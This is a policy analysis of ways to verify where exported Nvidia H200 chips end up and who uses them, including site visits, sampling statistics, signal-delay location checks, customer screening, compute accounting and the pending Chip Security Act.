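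| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Not invasive | Low | Forged papers and untraceable resales |
| Site visits | High | Invasive | High | Staged sites, too few inspectors |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during set-up | Moderate | Fake video |
| Guided video walkthroughs | Medium | Relatively invasive | Fairly low | Fake video or a staged room |
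| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Moderate | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Signal delay | High | Not invasive | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Stolen keys, and no reading while a chip is off |

Chip returns and signal delay get high ratings largely because they can show which country a chip is in. That is enough to check whether a chip has stayed in Malaysia, but not whether a Chinese buyer has kept a civilian-use promise, because a chip can move from a data centre in Guizhou to a naval base without leaving China.

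### Shipping documents

In the cheapest check, an auditor picks chips at random and follows each one on paper from the manufacturer to its final building. The licence, purchase order, invoice and end-user statement should all name the same parties, quantities and destination. The auditor then compares them with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's log of what arrived. If the licence covers 10,000 chips and the warehouse logged 9,200, the other 800 need an explanation. Avellar and Grunewald expect that language models could do much of the reading.

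They still rate the method low. Documents can be false, and the supply chain is long. Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and some through distributors, which supply many small resellers. An American seller is liable for a reseller's diversion only if it knew of the plan or ignored warning signs. American export law also binds the foreign reseller, but BIS usually can't inspect its records without help from the reseller's government.

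Smugglers take advantage of this. In *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, sends them on to China and disappears. The paperwork may be accurate until the chips are relabelled.

Documents are more useful for licensed H200s, where the exporter has named the buyer in advance. The documents also give the inspector a list of serial numbers, which every later check depends on.

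### Site visits

Before a visit, the company sends the inspectors its licence, its list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks, and the names of the staff who will receive them. At the site, the inspectors count the chips, read a random sample of serial numbers and check each one against the list. They photograph what they find, with the time and place recorded, and report any discrepancy. Even without a list, they may learn something, for example that the building is plainly too small for the number of chips it is supposed to hold.

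Visits need more staff than BIS has. Avellar and Grunewald note that the Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, and they doubt that even this would pay for enough staff. They would reserve visits for risky exports and for cases where a check that takes less staff time has found something odd.

The United States already has some experience with end-use visits in China. Beijing rejected them in 1995, during the Nanchang case, but in April 2004 the two governments' commerce departments exchanged letters setting up a procedure for them. The Chinese ministry arranges each visit and sends its officials along. American officers gained regular access, but only to places and on dates the ministry accepted, and some requests waited many months.

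BIS put pressure on the ministry through its Unverified List, which names foreign organisations whose reliability it could not confirm. Exporters lose certain licence exemptions when they sell to a listed company, and must get a signed statement from the company before sending it goods that require no licence. In October 2022 BIS set a 60-day deadline for host governments to allow visits. If a government missed it, the company could go on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days on the Entity List, a much harsher blacklist. BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List the same day. Visits then went ahead, and BIS removed about two dozen Chinese names in December and another 27 in August 2023.

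China admits American inspectors when refusing would hurt its own companies. That threat works only if the companies want American supplies. These visits also mostly concerned ordinary industrial goods at a known address, and confirming that a laboratory has its microscope is easier than accounting for 75,000 chips in working servers.

A criminal case from 2026 shows how someone might deceive an inspector. American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald summarise the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, and the replicas carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. If the allegations are true, an inspector could have checked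 every serial number without discovering that the real servers were gone.

An inspector can guard against this by checking people against the names sent in advance, examining labels for tampering and confirming that the equipment runs. A stronger test is to request an attestation from a working chip, a cryptographic proof of its identity that a sticker on an empty box cannot provide. Attestation takes longer than reading a sticker, so inspectors might read many stickers and request attestations from only some chips.

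### How many chips to check

Reading 75,000 serial numbers is impractical, so inspectors would check a sample, as the American laboratories do before export. If a share f of the chips is missing and the inspectors check n at random, the chance that they find at least one missing chip is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Chips missing from 75,000 | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 750 (1%) | 95% | Almost 100% |
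| 75 (0.1%) | 26% | 95% |

If finding a chip and reading its number takes five minutes, 300 checks would take 25 hours of work, which five inspectors could finish in a day. The 3,000 checks would take the same team more than a week.

Inspectors have to choose chips from the declared list and then ask to see them. If they instead pick servers while walking down an aisle, they can only pick chips that are present. The sample also has to cover every building. Suppose the chips are spread over ten data centres, all the missing ones came from one of them, and the team visits two at random. The team then has at most a 20% chance of noticing, however many chips it checks.

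Even a 1% loss would matter, because 750 H200s are enough to train a capable model. Each can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that speed over a long training run, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second across all 750 chips. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which the 750 chips could perform in about 128 days. DeepSeek's own figure of roughly 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, an earlier Nvidia chip, gives a similar estimate of 155 days.

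DeepSeek-V3 is far behind the best models of late 2026. But Chinese military units were asking for DeepSeek models in 2025, and the November rule on remote access treats about this much computing power as significant.

Repeated visits make it easier to detect smaller numbers of missing chips. Four visits a year with 300 checks each would raise the chance of noticing 75 missing chips from 26% to about 70%, as long as the chips stay missing. According to the formula for cheating in the section on trust, a 26% chance of detection deters someone who would lose at least 2.9 times as much from exposure as they would gain from cheating. At 70%, a loss half as large as the gain would be enough.

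Ordinary breakdowns complicate the count. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the owner of 75,000 chips would replace nearly 340 a year, more than four times the 75 a thief might take. A company could therefore hide a small diversion by reporting the chips as broken. The agreement would need a rule for broken chips, such as keeping them until an inspector has seen them.

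### Video inspections

Video lets an inspector look at a data centre more often without travelling to it. The cameras can be fixed in place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material, has cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and in the 1990s United Nations inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at Iraqi test stands for missile engines. Alternatively, an employee can carry a camera through the building while the inspector gives directions, which is easier where a company can't or won't install permanent equipment.

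Avellar and Grunewald suggest similar safeguards for fixed cameras and guided video walkthroughs. The auditor controls an encrypted video stream, and the recording contains signed data on time and place. Each fixed camera is in view of another, which would record any tampering. In a guided walkthrough, the auditor asks staff to do things they could not have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

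They give both versions a medium rating, partly because software can now generate convincing video that appears to come from a moving camera. The nuclear field has developed systems that combine cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around stored material. Such a system would force a cheat to fake several kinds of signal at once. It is also no easier to tell a working server from a good replica on camera than in person.

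Fixed cameras at a site in Guizhou would be most useful between inspections. A company given 72 hours' notice could bring back a few borrowed servers, but a camera on the loading bay might show them arriving. The Chinese government would probably object to a live feed that only the US government controlled. The joint team in the earlier draft clause could hold the recordings instead, but both sides would have to trust the storage system.

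### Returning randomly chosen chips

BIS could ask owners to send in their chips for inspection instead of sending inspectors out. It would first need a registry of serial numbers and owners. It would then pick some numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip's identity and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

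Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, although nobody uses it for export controls yet. Inspectors never enter the data centre. The owner has to remove working chips, but BIS could lend replacements from a reserve. The diplomatic posts would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a transplanted serial number, so the programme might begin in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

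Avellar and Grunewald argue that the returns would add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already make, but that depends on the sample size. Asking a company with 75,000 chips to return 300 would almost double the roughly 340 replacements expected in a year. That would still be a light burden, at 0.4% of its chips, but 3,000 returns would be a serious nuisance.

The short deadline makes it hard to smuggle a chip back across a border in time. Meeting it is much weaker evidence of where within China a chip was kept, because two days are probably enough to take a chip out of a military laboratory almost anywhere in the country and deliver it to the US consulate in Guangzhou.

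### Location from signal delay

An advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that it can use to sign messages and prove its identity. In a delay check, a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal travelled for at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 500 km of the landmark.

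Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, Malaysia, and the landmark server is just across the water in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen. A 30-millisecond reply only gives officials a reason to look again, because a congested or indirect connection can also slow a reply from Johor.

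*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares delay checks with satellite navigation. GPS can locate a device to within a few metres, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and someone can fake them with equipment costing about $200. Delay checks have an error of about 10 to 1,000 km but are harder to fake.

A later paper with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven academics and sets out the procedure:

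1. The operator rents or installs landmark servers, placing more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks send messages to each other to learn how delay relates to distance on the local networks.
3. The chip's owner sets its firewall to let the messages through.
4. The chip proves its identity to a landmark over an encrypted connection.
5. Several landmarks time the chip's replies, typically 20 times each, and keep the shortest time.
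6. The landmarks combine their results to mark out the area where the chip is likely to be.
7. The operator repeats the check over hours or days and flags a chip only if suspicious readings persist.

The paper cites one experiment in Europe that achieved a median error below 100 km with 80 landmarks, and another in the United States that achieved similar precision with 450. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but less reliable for a data centre close to a border.

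The cost of checking chips' locations is small compared with chip makers' profits. IAPS first estimated that setting up the system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. The newer estimate from Avellar and Grunewald is higher because it includes a dedicated network of landmarks. According to Transformer, it is based on 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. Existing cloud servers, which worked in a demonstration with Nvidia's H100, might cost less.

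The most serious weakness is that someone with physical access could extract a chip's key. A device in Johor could then answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call protecting this key the main security problem. One possible remedy is to identify chips by small variations in their hardware instead. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel recognised chips this way with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

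A cheat could also use a private fibre line to speed up replies. Landmarks estimate distance from ordinary internet traffic, which is slower than light in a straight fibre, so a chip on a fast private line can seem closer than it is. But no signal can travel faster than light does through air or space, 300 km per millisecond, so a round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds. An operator who accepts only very fast replies is therefore safe from this trick, but needs a landmark close to every data centre.

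Chips in a crate or a warehouse do not respond to landmarks, and much diversion happens in transit. If a registry shows BIS that a company bought 2,000 chips, but only 1,400 have ever responded to a landmark, BIS can ask about the other 600.

The method adds little for the H200s in Guizhou. With an error of 100 km, it cannot distinguish a civilian site from a barracks in the same city. American officials would also need reliable landmarks inside China, where the state's internet filtering can slow or divert traffic. Nvidia is developing its own location software, but reports suggest it will first support the newer Blackwell chips, which China cannot buy under licence. The H100 demonstration suggests that the H200, which is from the same generation, could support a similar check if both governments wanted one.

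### Undeclared chips and the lesson of Iraq

Every method described so far begins with a list of declared chips. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and accounted for the fuel, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at the same nuclear centre that the inspectors did not visit. The inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council had given them much wider powers. Avellar and Grunewald partly blame the failure on mechanical inspections of individual facilities. The IAEA later began planning its checks around everything it knew about a country, including evidence from outside the declared sites.

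A perfect count of licensed H200s could mislead in the same way, because it would leave out smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China.

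Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also mentioned intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's admission confirms that chips are smuggled but doesn't indicate the scale of the smuggling.

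Other evidence suggests a large trade. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, and a New York Times report of vendors openly selling H100s at a market in Shenzhen. Grunewald said that shipments ranged from a handful of chips to 10,000 that went straight into a data centre.

Satellites can find some of the places where such chips end up, because cooling equipment makes large data centres recognisable. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, the power needed for roughly 10,000 H100s. At that rate, 750 chips need less than a megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

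Public records leave large gaps too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there were 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and assigned 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole. But the data centres it had identified held only 15% of the total. Epoch looked mainly for large sites and used only open sources, so an intelligence agency could certainly find more. Small sites would still be hard to find because they employ few people and leave few documents.

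Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or their memory, and developers can increasingly train one model across several buildings, so no single building has to be conspicuous. If every new chip were registered when it left the factory, inspectors would only need to search for chips made earlier.

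The registry would work for Nvidia's chips if the company's manufacturers cooperated, but it would not cover chips made in China unless Beijing opened its factories to inspection. In practice, an American official would have to combine the registry with military tenders, customs data, informants and satellite images. The official would also have to treat a clean inspection in Guizhou as evidence only about Guizhou, not about the rest of China.

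### China's objections to tracking

Chinese officials have treated tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker chip the company sold in China, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to control a device or read its data. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and no "kill switches" for turning them off remotely.

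A delay check doesn't require a kill switch or access to the data a chip is processing. The landmark server receives only the chip's identity and measures how long its reply takes. IAPS describes the method as a way for owners to prove roughly where their chips are, which they could refuse to do. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks or similar measures, but not kill switches. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft bars features that would weaken a chip's cybersecurity or disable the chip without due process.

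But China has some reason to worry about what might come later. IAPS itself discusses disabling or slowing down chips whose location cannot be verified. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests similar penalties after failed checks, once the system has proved accurate. Four of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared included kill switches. A Chinese buyer also can't easily tell a harmless update for timing messages from one that does more, particularly if the American manufacturer can keep sending updates.

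Letting Chinese engineers inspect the software and run some of the landmarks would answer part of the objection. Site visits would avoid it altogether, because an inspector can read serial numbers without changing anything on the chip, though they require letting a foreigner into the building. Scher and Thiergart likewise write that physical inspections could begin at once but need access, while checks on the chip might reveal no more than its general location but need better security than current hardware offers. Beijing may well reject both, and its argument against tracking software would be a weak reason to refuse visits.

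China's most recent public statement was broader, and the published remarks do not mention tracking. In July 2026, its Washington embassy responded to plans to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual US defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that embassy spokesman Liu Chang warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

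American chip companies also have objections. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him otherwise in technical discussions. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but its work on location software makes it hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible.

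The industry's commercial worry is more persuasive. Foreign customers who distrust tracked chips might buy from Huawei instead, even if its chips are worse. If a tracking requirement drove them away, the United States would have fewer chips to track.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). CBO expects the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost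 of $12 million up to 2031.

If Commerce relied on company attestations, it would add another signature to the ones it already collects. Audits would be better, but the text calls them "periodic" and does not require surprise visits. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company could remove incriminating equipment before a scheduled inspection. The version Rehman quotes also permits, but does not require, a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Without that record, inspectors would have no reliable list to sample from.

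The bill is also better suited to detecting smuggling than to verifying civilian-use commitments. It calls for mechanisms that show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to "destinations of concern". An H200 legally in Guizhou is already in China, and the wording leaves it unclear whether later moving it to a military site would count as illegal diversion.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott backed it and the other chip measures on the day of Huang's testimony. His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach them to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The House text now includes all three, and Congress is on track to pass them within days, according to a Bloomberg report cited in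 AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). If the final law keeps the committee's timetable and Trump signs it this month, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the first requirements.

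## Checking who uses the computing power and for what purpose

Even if inspectors find all 75,000 H200s in their declared buildings in Guizhou, a defence institute could still be using some of them through an ordinary cloud account. Detecting this requires checking who owns the cloud provider's customers, how much computing power they buy and what they use it for.

Avellar and Grunewald rate four ways of doing this. The ratings below are theirs.

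| Method | Who does it | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer (KYC) checks | The exporter's compliance staff or an accredited auditor | Medium | Not invasive | Hidden owners |
| Audits of the KYC checks | Accredited auditors, then BIS | Medium | Not invasive | Leaving a customer out |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | An accredited auditor | Low | Not invasive | A plausible front company |
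| Audits of computing power supplied | The cloud provider, with review by BIS or an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Spreading work over several providers |

A "medium" rating means a sophisticated actor can get round the method, and a "low" rating means a moderately resourced actor can defeat it alone. The ratings are judgements, not test results. Three of the location checks were rated "high", but none of these methods were.

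### Finding out who the customer is

In a KYC check, the exporter first collects documents showing the customer's registered name and number, its owners, directors and subsidiaries, the address where the chips will be and their intended use. The customer signs a statement ruling out military use. The exporter then checks all these names against five sets of US government lists, including the Entity List and the list of military end users. Finally, it certifies to BIS that it has identified the real owners and dealt with any warning signs. Many exporters now do little more than collect the documents. Avellar and Grunewald would require the full procedure only for risky sales, such as an order too large for the buyer's business.

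Ownership is the hardest part to check. Suppose a blacklisted defence group owns 60% of an investment company, which owns 60% of a cloud start-up. The group controls the start-up through the investment company, even though multiplying the two shares gives it only 36%. Searching the blacklists for the start-up's name would turn up nothing. The Affiliates Rule, which the United States has suspended, would cover the start-up because it counts majority ownership at each level.

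Commercial software such as WireScreen traces ownership chains through company filings. It will miss a shareholder who secretly holds shares for someone else, and any link not in its database. Checking buyers against sanctions lists also misses the many Chinese military suppliers that the US has not sanctioned. The check takes place before the sale, so a start-up that passes in March can accept a navy contract in June.

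CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips, had $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. If they did, Nvidia's checks failed for one of its more prominent customers.

### Auditing the seller's checks

An exporter earns money when a customer passes its screening, so it has a reason not to screen carefully. Guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) forbids exporters from "self-blinding", for example by telling their sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with a product. A know-your-customer (KYC) audit tests whether the exporter screened its customers properly.

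In Avellar and Grunewald's version, the exporter files a report from an accredited auditor or screening platform on every customer that buys more than a set number of chips in 12 months. BIS software compares the reports with licences and shipping records, and flags any customer that exceeded the limit without a report. BIS officers then review the risky cases. Without the comparison, an exporter could avoid scrutiny by not reporting a customer.

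A buyer can still stay under the limit by splitting its order among several companies with the same secret owner.

Until November 2026, cloud providers had less legal reason to investigate their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet fell outside its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that exemption and requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

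*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had set its own limit a week earlier, a 51% non-Chinese quota for partners that rent out its chips abroad. An auditor can check a percentage more easily than a purpose, but first has to know whether the quota applies to chips, hours or revenue. If it applies to chips, a partner with 20,000 H200s could rent 9,800 of them to Chinese customers, about 13 times the number that triggers the BIS licence requirement.

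### Comparing the declared use with the business

In an end-use check, the customer declares its line of business, what work it plans to run and where. An auditor who knows the country compares the declaration with company registers, annual reports and accounts. A small biology laboratory that orders thousands of chips would need to explain why.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low because a determined buyer can create or acquire a company whose business justifies the order. In China, the buyer may not need a front company. A real mapping company can truthfully declare that it trains models to recognise objects in aerial photographs, and its accounts will match the declaration. The auditor would have no reason to suspect that the air force was one of the company's clients.

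The November rule depends on this kind of declaration because it exempts one purpose from the licence requirement. Data centres do not need a licence to supply Chinese companies with computing power for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. Systems that generate text, images, video or code do not qualify, as TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* explains. But an online retailer could declare 5,000 chips for recommending products and train a language model on them at night. The declaration would fit the retailer's business, so an auditor would need the data centre's records to discover the language model.

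### Counting the computing power

A cloud provider knows which machines it gave each customer and for how long. In a compute provisioning audit, it uses its allocation logs, bills and usage measurements to calculate each customer's total, and reports the totals to BIS or an auditor twice a year. The formula is

operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer's work achieves. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H200s for 30 days and achieves 40%. Each chip can perform 989 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per second, and 30 days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is

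989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 2,000 ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 60% of the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3, so the customer could finish training a model of that size in about 48 days. If the customer had declared that it was running payroll software, the auditor would have good reason to question that declaration.

The result is only as accurate as the utilisation figure. If the provider can't measure utilisation, it has to assume a value or estimate it from power use. If the true figure were 20%, the total would fall by half. An H200 is also about twice as fast at 8-bit operations, which developers increasingly use for training. Chip-hours, of which this customer used 1.44 million, come directly from the bill and are harder to dispute.

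An auditor cannot tell from the total what the work was for. The customer could have used the 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train a weather model or a targeting model, or to run a finished model. DeepSeek-V3 needs roughly 74 billion operations to process a token (a word or part of one), so the same total would cover about 28 trillion tokens, which might come from shoppers' questions or from intercepted messages. Military work can also be too small to stand out. The sixteen chips that a Chinese military laboratory asked for in 2025 would account for less than 1% of this customer's total.

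A running total shows how much work chips do over a period, which the November threshold can miss because it measures only capacity at one time. A data centre that rented 700 H200s to Chinese customers would stay under the limit, but over a year at 40% utilisation those chips would perform 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train DeepSeek-V3 more than twice. A promise meant to prevent the training of large models would therefore also need a limit on the yearly total.

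The auditor also has to look for computing power that nobody was billed for. Ten thousand chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. Suppose the provider bills customers for 18 million and can show that chips were idle or under repair for another 2.1 million. The remaining 1.5 million chip-hours equal about 700 chips running all quarter. In this approach, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities and tries to show that too few hours are left over for a violation.

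The check was designed to rule out large training runs, for which a small gap in the records may not matter. But a military user running sixteen chips all quarter would use only 0.16% of the site's capacity. To rule out a user that small, the provider would have to account for almost every hour of the site's computing time.

A customer can also avoid notice by buying a little computing power from each of several providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Competing companies within one country might agree to that, but it is harder to imagine companies from different countries doing so, such as Alibaba sharing its customer list with Amazon.

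### Following one customer through the logs

Access logs help identify who used the computing power. An auditor picks a customer and compares its contract with the account that paid the bills, the people who logged in, the internet addresses they used and the machines they received. Five start-ups that pay from one bank account may be one customer. Logins from a military academy's network would be stronger evidence of who the user is, although a careful user would connect through an ordinary office.

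The draft clause in the section on wording lets a joint team examine ten customers on each of four visits a year. If a site has 400 customers and the team picks ten at random each time, it has only about a 10% chance of examining any given customer in a year. The team should therefore choose mostly customers with unusual ownership, sudden increases in usage or links to a military contract.

A provider could edit its logs before the inspection team visits. To make this harder, it could send the team a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The team would learn nothing about the customers from the code, but could later use it to check that the log had not changed. This does not help if the provider made a false entry in the first place, or if the customer is a reseller. If a reseller rents 500 chips and divides them among 30 clients, the provider's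 logs may show only the reseller, and the team would have to repeat the whole inspection at the reseller.

### Evidence from outside the data centre

The best evidence of purpose often comes from the military user. A Chinese procurement notice usually names the buyer, the product and, after the award, the supplier. An analyst can check the supplier's registration number against the list of declared customers. Suppose a mapping company wins a contract for drone software in March, and its use of the H200s triples in April. The joint team would then know to request that company's records, though this would not prove a breach, because the company might have done the military work on other machines.

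Beijing can reduce the supply of such evidence. In 2023 several Chinese data services restricted foreign users' access to company records and academic papers.

Research papers can be even more informative, since they name the authors' employers and often the chips they used. Outsiders learned from such papers about the military intelligence tool built on Meta's Llama model. Because scientists want credit for their work, they sometimes publish details that a cloud customer would hide. But a paper may appear a year after the work, and the most sensitive projects never produce one.

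Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI. There is precedent in arms control. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq gave UN inspectors many weapons documents and admitted that it had put biological agents into bombs and missiles. An engineer in a data centre might know that a "logistics company" is really a navy office. But a Chinese employee who told American officials could face prosecution for espionage, so few are likely to volunteer. An agreement could let staff report to the joint team without penalty, but staff would have to trust Beijing to honour that protection before they spoke up.

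Intelligence agencies may already know from intercepted messages who a customer works for, but it is hard to use that information without exposing its source. In 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite pictures of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea to support a request for an inspection. A satellite picture reveals relatively little about how a government obtained it. Satellites can't photograph how a rented cloud account is used, so American officials might have to choose between revealing an intercept and making an accusation they can't support. They would avoid that choice by using the intercept only to decide which ten customers the team examines.

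### Reading prompts and outputs

Providers that run a model for their customers, instead of renting them bare machines, can see the prompts customers send and the answers they get. They can pass both through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "probably civilian" and "possibly military". Scher and Thiergart compare such classifiers to the filters that online platforms use to enforce their rules.

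Prompts can reveal details of a user's purpose that an auditor could not learn by counting chip-hours. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for a surveillance tool. According to the users' text, the tool reported on protests in the West to Chinese security services.

Most alarms from a classifier that flags military prompts would be false. Suppose a provider handles 10 million prompts a day, of which 100 are for military work. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Counting alarms per customer would help, because a defence institute should trigger them repeatedly, while a novelist writing about submarines would probably stop triggering them after a few months.

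Even more accurate classifiers would miss some military use. A customer that rents bare machines and runs its own copy of an open-weight model need not show the provider any text. Much military office work looks like civilian office work, and a user can remove the names of units and weapons before asking for a translation.

Scanning prompts intrudes heavily on privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses and divorces, and companies paste in source code and product designs. If a classifier in Guizhou sent flagged text to Washington, China would regard it as a spying tool, and Americans would object just as strongly to one that sent their text to Beijing. A less intrusive scheme would keep all text with the provider and tell the joint team only how many times each customer was flagged. The team could test the classifier by opening an account and sending prompts with military content. But tests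 from the team's own account would not reveal whether the provider had exempted a favoured customer from scanning.

### The Gulf agreements as a comparison

Two foreign buyers have already accepted American oversight in return for chips. In November 2025 the United States approved sales to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Each could buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are much more advanced than the H200. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not say what those requirements were.

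The terms may not have been complete when the approvals came out. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was still "engaging" with the two companies about the requirements. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publicising them.

More is public about G42 than about Humain because G42 has described its own plans. G42 says its chips will operate in a "Regulated Technology Environment" approved under BIS guidelines. This is a separate computing system with controls on entry and logins, background checks on staff, continuous logging and barriers between regulated chips and the rest. In February 2026, the company announced a further "assurance framework" (The National, 2026). G42 says the framework would continuously show where each American chip is, who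 controls it and whether its use is authorised. The company also intends to track computing use cryptographically at "token level". In the announcement, G42 did not explain how this would work or who would hold the records.

The public terms are easier to judge next to those for H200 sales to China:

| Subject | G42 and Humain | H200 buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| Security | "Rigorous" requirements, unpublished; G42 describes its own controls | A written description of the building's security |
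| Reporting | Required, but with no published content or timetable | A list of intended remote users with the application |
| Location of chips | G42 plans continuous verification | No continuing check in the January rule |
| Use of chips | G42 plans to track authorised use | A certificate of non-military use |
| Inspectors' access | No published right of entry; G42 promises "structured engagement channels" | No right of entry in the rule |

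G42's plan is more ambitious than anything in the Chinese licences, but most of it was still a statement of intent in July 2026, when the United States let the UAE government and approved companies, including G42 and its subsidiary Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the official notice cited the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return.

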